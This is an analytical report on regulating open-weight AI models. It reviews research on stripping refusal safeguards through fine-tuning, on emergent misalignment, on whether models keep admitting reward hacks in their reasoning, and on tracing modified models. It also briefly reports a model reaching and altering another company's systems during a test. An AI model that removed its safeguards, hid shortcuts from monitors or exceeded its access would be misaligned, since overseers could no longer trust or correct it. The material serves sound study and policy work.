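The signatories say that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

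The letter's recurring comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety than on competition. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but someone who wants the unsafe version has no reason to switch.

The signatories' conduct also suggests that supporting open weights doesn't require leaving modification entirely free. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids users from removing safety measures, and Amazon imposed a similar rule on Ergo a few months after signing.

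Both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, whether open or closed, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed ones. According to The Decoder, former Commerce Department official Christopher Padilla called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

The US government backed away from restricting open models, at least for a while. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release relies on companies volunteering their closed models. The framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. How to handle Chinese models remained unsettled.

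### Masnick's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models but asked for mandatory testing, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company wanted to ban the things that make open models good.

His sharpest point is that if regulators test every capable model before release, a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors, because the tests will catch dangerous abilities however the model acquired them. This is a good argument about misuse by criminals, but Anthropic mainly justifies the crackdown by the danger of authoritarian governments building stronger models for their armies and police. A government could keep such a model secret, so testing before public release would not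 catch it.

Masnick also argues in Techdirt that mandatory testing can turn into box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* observes that a rich lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, although the law firm finds Anthropic's security argument sound in principle.

Anthropic's proposed exemption for less capable models would help a university that trains a small model from scratch. It would do much less for a two-person firm that fine-tunes K3, because the tuned model is roughly as capable as K3. If the testing rule covered derivative models, the firm would face the same tests as Moonshot. Masnick's objection therefore applies more strongly to those who modify models than to the original developers he mostly discusses.

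### Whose values the safeguards express

A model's refusals reflect decisions by the company that trained it, and often the laws of the country where that company operates. People elsewhere may reasonably disagree with those decisions.

Chinese models are the clearest example. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a policy brief from a New York think tank, points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's content rules. Masnick answers worries about Chinese government influence by noting that anyone who runs the weights themselves can adjust the model. A newspaper in Taiwan might retrain Qwen to discuss Taiwanese independence frankly. Technically, the newspaper would be removing a training-time constraint, just as someone does when they remove refusals about weapons.

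Durable safeguards are less attractive because a method that stopped everyone from removing refusals about nerve agents could also help a government make political censorship permanent in every copy of a model. Developers would choose which refusals to protect, and people in other countries would have to accept their choice.

American safeguards can also be a poor fit. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that their providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

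Governments have similar reasons to want models they can adapt. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, notes growing calls for national control over AI. He expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

The argument is persuasive where societies disagree, such as over political speech, sexual content or how frankly a chatbot should discuss drugs. It gives little reason to let people train a model to help make a biological weapon, since hardly any country sees that as a legitimate difference in values. A supporter could accept a short list of internationally agreed prohibitions and still leave everything else to whoever modifies the model.

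### A right, a lost cause or a bad bargain

Some people consider modification a right. They think anyone who downloads a model may study and alter it without explaining why, in the tradition of the open-source pioneers whom the letter praises. Free speech law might support them, though Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Cases where the training itself wrongs somebody, or where a single modified model could endanger thousands of people, should count against this view. For example, anyone who supports the British bill against optimising models to create child sexual abuse material already accepts that the right has limits. Figures on average harm would not refute the view, since people have the right to do many things that carry some risk.

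Others argue that constraints are futile. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. This view would be wrong if built-in safeguards made harmful retraining too expensive for most attackers, or if misuse fell noticeably after hubs removed dangerous models. Khawam partly disagrees with it because he thinks governments can still control the services around a published model.

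Futility is also an awkward argument for open release, because if nobody can constrain a model after publication, developers and regulators have more reason to be careful beforehand. To avoid this conclusion, supporters must also argue that somebody else would soon publish an equally capable model. That may not stay true. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models, and he suspected that the steady supply of highly capable ones was ending. In October, however, Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro too.

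The third version of the argument is that constraints might prevent some harm, but their disadvantages outweigh that benefit. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that fear of open models is letting China gain ground. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* criticizes people who want to restrict Chinese models for citing little or no evidence of the threat to national security.

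This version of the argument is the easiest to test. Serious attacks that could not have been carried out without modified open models would count against it, as would evidence that testing or registration places very little burden on modifiers. Brookings' complaint is fair, but the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it seems, since the letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace.

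### What supporters would do instead

The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means enforcing the law against people who misuse a model. Uren's newsletter gives an example from outside AI. In July, a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. The authorities convicted them without regulating anyone's software. But the sentences came about two years after the attack, and the US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Society can absorb losses like these while police pursue the attackers, but it could not absorb a pandemic in the same way.

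Supporters also want stronger defences, so that misuse does less damage whichever model the attacker has. Nvidia founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools. It started with 37 members, according to The Next Web, and The Decoder later reported more than 230.

In the third part of their programme, the signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* cites existing funding of $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open scientific models at the Allen Institute for AI. But it describes American efforts as a collection of projects with no accountable owner or predictable release schedule.

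### Hedlin's purchase commitment

Hedlin proposes much more money through an advance market commitment, in which the federal government would promise a set sum to any American developer whose open-weight model meets published criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Investors are wary of companies that give their main product away, and a guaranteed buyer would help those companies raise money.

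Hedlin thinks the commitment should be tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be more than 60 times the Allen Institute's funding. He also wants some federal agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models when they buy AI. Officials call distillation theft, but he suggests that closed developers sell others the right to distil their models.

He accepts more constraint than most people who defend open weights. He expects these models to need their own safety rules, and he wants safeguards that are hard to remove, which would limit what someone modifying a model could do even if no law forbade it. His reasons are partly diplomatic, since if the United States and China both had frontier open-weight models, each would give up something comparable by agreeing to common standards.

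How much protection the government got for its money would depend on the safety criteria. Officials would need to test the model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to avoid paying billions for refusals that a modifier could soon remove.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute would offer developers legal protection instead of money. Competitors that coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, even when discussing a security threat. Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems. The leading laboratories have therefore asked for a safe harbour, which would protect this cooperation from antitrust liability.

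Under the Institute's proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. American companies currently release open models when it suits them, so developers can't plan around the next one. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to run the same model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

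The independent evaluation constrains the original developer, which is closer to Anthropic's position than to Masnick's, but after release anyone could retrain the model. Much would also depend on what happened when a model failed the evaluation, because a laboratory that could keep its antitrust protection without releasing anything would have a reason to want its model to fail.

The politics are also difficult. The Trump administration has criticised AI companies' request for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials who suspect the companies of protecting their market might prefer the Institute's version, because it would make the companies publish competitors to their own products.

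### Releases that nobody can recall

The main reply to these arguments is that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it. Keeping a safe model private for six months deprives the public of six months of benefits, but if a released model proves dangerous, the danger lasts as long as people keep useful copies. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would therefore make access to the American market depend on safety tests for both open and closed models.

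Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* makes a similar argument, citing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached and altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously than its closed predecessor.

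The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release. But they argue that withholding models is also risky, because closed models can be breached or misused and defenders would have fewer tools of their own. Masnick adds that delay can have lasting effects. If a generation of programmers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models could become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and a later American release might not displace them.

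This answer is reasonably strong for cybersecurity. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, which makes an old model less useful to attackers. The answer is much weaker for biology, where defences take longer to build and a copy saved in 2026 might still help someone make a pathogen long after better models have appeared.

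## How well built-in constraints withstand later training

How much the original developer can do alone depends on whether its safeguards survive later training. Recent tests provide fairly clear evidence on how well refusals survive. Safeguards that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge seem to hold up better, though that evidence is less certain. The tests provide almost no evidence about constraints on the training process.

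### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons so far, covering 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering, including one that used TAR.

They tampered with each model in nine ways. Six trained the model on harmful examples, two trained it on harmless ones, and one altered its internal activations while it ran. Training results depend heavily on settings such as the length and speed of training, so a search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and method.

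An automated grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that comply and are specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues accepted a setting only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search would have favoured models that comply with every request but have lost much of their ability. For example, one method's most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

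A model's worst-case score is the highest it reached under any of the nine methods within that limit. It exceeded 0.74 for every model, including the hardened ones. At least one method therefore made each model give detailed answers to harmful requests while leaving its general ability nearly intact. A score of 0.74 does not mean that a model answered 74% of the requests, or that its answers would have worked in practice. The score also measures the level after tampering, not the increase; Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering.

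TAR had the clearest effect of the five defences. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama model's 0.88. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Failure to follow the answer format explained only part of that gap, so someone who wanted a harmful model would do better to start from the ordinary one.

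Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After being tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength training, however, models with defences tuned this way all still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. Such defences might help a firm whose data contains a few harmful examples, but they don't stop someone determined to remove the safety constraints.

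In a smaller trial, larger models were no harder to alter. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Both are still much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

TamperBench mainly tests refusal. A model that refuses to explain something often still has the information, so the modifier only has to remove the refusal. Training on filtered data may instead leave a model without the information, even if it doesn't refuse. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit could test such models, but they did not do so in this study. The 0.74 result therefore provides little evidence about data filtering, and StrongREJECT would be a poor way to test it because a confident wrong answer could score well.

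People without a research team can also remove a model's refusals. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model answered questions the original had refused. Google described this kind of removal as a known technical challenge for all open models.

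### Why inventors and outside testers get different results

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Part of the gap comes from counting examples in one case and steps in the other, since one step usually processes a batch of examples. For instance, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps in batches of 32. The difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap, because TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

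Much of the rest comes from how the two sides test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that tries to scramble a model's internal response to harmful requests. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test always used the examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the test five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The developers' figure fell within the range of the five runs, so it was accurate, but it came from an order that happened to favour the defence.

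TAR had the same problem. Its inventors had reported that accuracy on the biosecurity questions stayed near chance in two of the original tests and reached about 45% in a third. When Qi and colleagues repeated these three tests, the highest-scoring run in each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. An early version of TAR also scored about 25% on the standard form of the questions but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a chat format, so it had kept more of its knowledge than the lower score suggested.

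Averages can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a modifier needs only one attack to succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's average result over many attacks, most of which were variations on one kind of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that people who develop defences make narrower claims, like the ratings for household safes. One such rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

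Inventors of defences also have to stop testing at some point, but someone modifying a model can keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested how defences hold up under longer training. It applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three speeds. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

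One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but the defended model had lost about a third of its general ability before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they don't know whether VAA would survive a longer attack. They did not test SEAM, but they did test CTRAP, which also tries to make harmful training wreck the model. On Zephyr with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the training damaged the model but did not wreck it.

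*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that simulates longer attacks than were practical with earlier methods. The paper reports that PATCHER reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, but those figures come from only one of the three sets of harmful training data. After training on that set, 18% of the requests in a standard test succeeded, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After training on another set, the figures were 71% and 76%. PATCHER is probably an improvement, but how much it helps depends on the data the modifier chooses.

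A defence that survived every kind of fine-tuning would not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning were still vulnerable to tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. In most cases, a regulator that wanted to rely on a developer's safeguards would therefore have to commission such tests itself.

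### Losing safeguards by accident

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. But the search picked the most harmful of 40 settings each time, so a firm that tuned the model once with sensible settings would probably do less damage.

Particular data can have much larger effects. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input, using four harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had selected harmless recordings that were close to harmful content in the model's internal representation. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that weakened a model's safeguards with harmless text chosen in a similar way. An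 accident could be this bad, but few firms would choose such data by chance, so these results don't measure how often such accidents happen.

Researchers have several explanations for why safeguards are so easy to damage. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer and change only a small share of the weights. Another explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so a model tends to return to its earlier behaviour when someone trains it again.

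Some safety training does last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained AI agents to act safely, then trained them to be helpful, and measured how much of the benefit remained:

$$\text{Persist} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is a model with safety training only, $H$ has helpfulness training only, and $S, H$ has safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means the whole benefit survived, and 0 means none did. The benefit largely persisted in every model tested. However, this was an easy test, because the helpfulness training was not intended to undo the safety training.

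*Alignment Inertia* (2026) also reports mixed results, describing alignment as "selectively sticky". Some of a model's decisions were hard to change even with legitimate instructions from the company running it, and fine-tuning sometimes made them harder to change. A modifier could therefore lose a safeguard they wanted to keep while an unwanted behavior remains.

Safety training seems to last longer when it starts during pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models with safety built into pretraining kept it much better through later tuning than models that received it only afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a related effect. A model given extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI behaved badly in 9% of tests after post-training, compared with 34% for a model given the same post-training but not the extra text. The effect is hard to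 predict, though. A model given extra text about badly behaved AI also misbehaved less than the comparison models after post-training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones. For example, a model that learns to give bad financial advice might start giving callous answers to questions about relationships. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of refusals, in which the model only becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

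*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one narrowly trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Later training can make a model misaligned even when the data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested models trained on unusual but harmless preferences. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 150 times each. The questions came from Betley et al. (2025), which drew attention to emergent misalignment. A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.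 Among the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Another team had measured 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and they came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Different questions and scoring rules probably explain some of the disagreement. If the link with size holds, people who tune the most capable open-weight models are the most exposed.

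*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also offers modifiers a practical remedy. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem while losing less than 10% of the performance on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules on one narrow task and found none that clearly improved broad behaviour without making the model worse at the task. They also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. An original developer could perhaps use this to warn modifiers where fine-tuning is likely to harm a model's behaviour.

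The cause is still uncertain. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misbehaving "persona" that the model already contains, or the model may infer a bad intention from the data. The cause may also have more to do with the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tries to make these explanations easier to compare by measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training, and by pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Developers who modify a model could borrow this design, because checking only whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests would miss much of the problem.

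### Whether a model keeps the benefit of a process rule

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model trained under Google's rule on written reasoning still mentions its shortcuts after an organisation that does not follow the rule trains it further with reinforcement learning. The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that the model would mention them less often.

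One reason is that the usual training rewards depend on whether an answer is correct or has the right format, not on whether an overseer can follow the reasoning (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). Readability sometimes improves anyway, but it often stops improving or gets worse as training continues. Mikulik and co-authors warned in 2025 that large amounts of such training could make models drift away from legible English. They also noted that a grader can influence the reasoning without reading it, for example if the grader learned its preferences from people who had read the reasoning.

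Experiments with models that handle both images and text had similar results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the written reasoning generally became a less faithful account of the answer during reward training, even when researchers added more varied data. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reward training can raise a model's score while leaving its use of shortcuts partly unstated. In Google's comparison run, however, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant when the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Someone who modifies a model using a similar grader might therefore preserve the habit of mentioning hacks for a while, but this evidence comes from a single small run in which Google was continuing its own training.

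The closest direct test, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), used small simulated learners instead of language models. The learners first learned rules of conduct from simulated humans, then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. In one group of networks, the probability of breaking the rules was below 0.007 before the change and rose to 0.999 afterwards at the fastest training speed. At every speed tested, it passed 0.99 within five exposures to each situation. Networks that kept replaying the earlier data during the new training retained the learned behaviour.

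A language model with trillions of weights might forget much more slowly than these small networks, but the result on replay suggests that a developer could publish examples of honest reasoning along with the weights, for modifiers to mix into their own training. The modifiers would have to want to use the examples, though, which require extra computing and don't improve the score on the task.

A developer could instead train the model to reason in a way that overseers can follow. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a method for this that is also meant to avoid teaching the model to produce readable reasoning while secretly keeping the ability to hide things, though the paper states that no training objective can guarantee this. Even if the method worked perfectly, the developer would still have to find out whether the habit survived training by whoever modifies the model next.

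### What a modifier must spend

The three kinds of constraint look quite different when compared by what someone needs to undo them:

| Constraint | What the modifier needs | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | A few examples or existing software | From cents to a few dollars |
| Hardened refusals | Harmful examples and more training | Probably tens of dollars at most for a small model |
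| Knowledge left out of pretraining | A suitable collection of the missing texts | About $50 to $80 in tests on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters |
| A rule about how training is done | Nothing, because the modifier sets the rules of the next run | Nothing beyond the training already planned |

Refusals that withstand more fine-tuning cost little more to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

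The same caution applies to the twentyfold gain that Glarou and Jaggi achieved by adding suppression to filtering. Training their 1.03-billion-parameter model on the 2.09 million tokens it needed to recover took about

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.09 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That comes to about 4 cents, compared with a fifth of a cent after filtering alone, at the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their protein models. The suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one for much longer, so this figure understates the full cost of recovery. A twentyfold increase would matter a great deal for a model that cost $50,000 to restore, but nobody has yet shown that the increase holds at that size.

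The cost of recovery seems to grow with model size. In the protein experiments, a model with 20 times as many parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to recover. If that trend held, recovery in a 300-billion-parameter model would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This estimate is highly uncertain because the trend comes from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and language models may behave differently. A cost of $70,000 would deter most hobbyists but wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

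That leaves the need for data as the more promising barrier, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder an attacker. The barrier would also weaken if AI models could help find and prepare the texts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance largely just increases the resources an attack requires.

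Process rules cost money to keep rather than to remove. The modifier has to design the grader carefully, perhaps replay old examples, and test whether the model still reports its shortcuts.

### An experiment that would settle more of the dispute

Existing studies use different models, attacks and definitions of recovery. A better experiment would start from one model design, much larger than 8 billion parameters, and produce several versions. One would have ordinary refusals, one would have hardened refusals, one would lack knowledge of a harmless stand-in subject such as medicine, and one would have learned programming by reward under Google's rule. Each would need a matched control without the constraint.

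The researchers would then give the weights to outside teams with budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. Some teams would try to undo the constraint, and others would tune the model for a business task. Each budget would have to cover staff, data and computing, and no team would receive a ready-made collection of the missing medical texts. The organisers would publish the worst result for each budget, along with any loss of general ability.

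For the process rule, the teams would use reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks with tempting shortcuts. Some graders would see only the final answer, while others would also see the reasoning. The organisers could measure how often each model admitted its shortcuts, then use the persistence formula above to calculate how much of the rule's benefit survived. For example, if the model admitted 90% of its shortcuts on release and 60% after the new training, while a control without the rule admitted 50% after the same training, only a quarter of the benefit would have survived.

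If even the teams with $1 million could not restore the missing knowledge, the original developer could apply most of the constraint alone for subjects like that one. If honest reasoning survived when graders saw only the answer but not when they saw everything, it would be enough to require that graders see only the answer, and fine-tuning services could enforce much of that rule. If honest reasoning faded under both kinds of grader, modifiers would have to train for it, and someone would have to persuade or oblige them.

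## Whether a modified model can be traced

An obligation on modifiers works only if someone can show which model a derivative came from and who changed it. Licences and registries depend on the same two facts. Researchers are now fairly good at identifying a derivative's parent model by comparing the derivative's weights or answers with those of other models. The weights contain much less evidence about who modified the model, so an investigator can be certain of the parent without knowing whom to contact.

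### What uploaders disclose

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent model, when the site hosted more than 1.5 million. Some of the rest have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. The site has since nearly doubled in size. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models, including 1,145,805 created in 2025.

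Erfan and colleagues then compiled a standard record for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using what its uploader had published. On average, the records contained 19.5% of the information expected from a model card, and only 39% listed any training datasets. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong.

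Most models are only a few steps from an original model, but some lines of descent are much longer. Horwitz and colleagues found that 55% of language models were one step from an original, and just over 5% were at least five steps away. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found lines of nearly 40 generations. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) followed 109,211 models through chains of fine-tuning and traced 90.1% of them to 161 originals. An investigator with an unlabelled model can therefore start with a short list of likely ancestors. Finding the immediate parent is harder, partly because some parents are no longer available. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the hub, and 3,038 references to one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were broken.

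According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. Shorter cards make it harder to find out how the modifier trained the model. Automatic text can help with tracing, though, because the popular programs for merging models typically write the parents' names into the card. People pass on information less reliably. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that only 27.6% of models trained on datasets with complete licence notices kept the notice.

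Software can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* predicts missing details from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Across 317,133 language models, these predictions raised the number of family lines with a known method of modification from 31,795 to 131,788. But they only show how someone made a model, such as by fine-tuning or merging. The family lines still depend on the parents that uploaders declared, so finding an undeclared parent takes a different kind of test.

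### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started from different random weights to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit where it is, so a fine-tuned copy does have similar units in the same positions as the original.

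Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test for anyone who has both models' weights. The tester takes a layer from each model and pairs up the units so that the pairs are as similar as possible. The next step is to calculate how well the paired positions agree:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units in the layer and $d_i$ is the distance between the positions of the two units in pair $i$. The value of $r$ is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. The tester converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability that models that started independently would agree this strongly, and combines the p-values from all layers.

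Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, which made 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. It also did not falsely link two models trained the same way on the same data from different random starting weights.

Someone could hide a model's origin from this version of the test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different internal signals, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves both signals together, so the pairings still agree. This version also worked after they retrained single layers from scratch, but it lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

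Both versions show that two models are related, but not which is the parent, or whether both were fine-tuned from the same original. To reconstruct whole family trees, Horwitz and colleagues combined the distance between models' weights with the models' upload dates, since a parent almost always appears on the hub before its child. They identified the correct parent 79% to 85% of the time in three model families. That is accurate enough to guide an investigation, but hardly enough for a regulator to fine someone without other evidence.

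### Comparing answers

If a company offers a modified model only through an API, an outsider can't examine its weights but can still ask it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent. They choose prompts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. They then calculate how often the two models choose the same next token:

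$$\mu = \frac{\text{prompts on which both models choose the same token}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

A high agreement rate $\mu$ between the candidate and the suspect is weak evidence of parentage by itself, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its parents. The tester names the candidate as the parent only if the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

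In two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. The test used 3,000 prompts per model. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also named more false ones, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to ancestry. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct in the more varied collection.

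The study's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody tried to disguise a model's origin. Someone who deliberately altered a model's answers might escape detection.

### Marks placed before release

A developer can also prepare for tracing before releasing a model. In a common method, the developer trains the model to answer a secret prompt with an unlikely reply. If a suspect model later gives the same reply to that prompt, it probably descends from the developer's model. The tester needs only the prompt, the expected reply and a way to query the suspect model.

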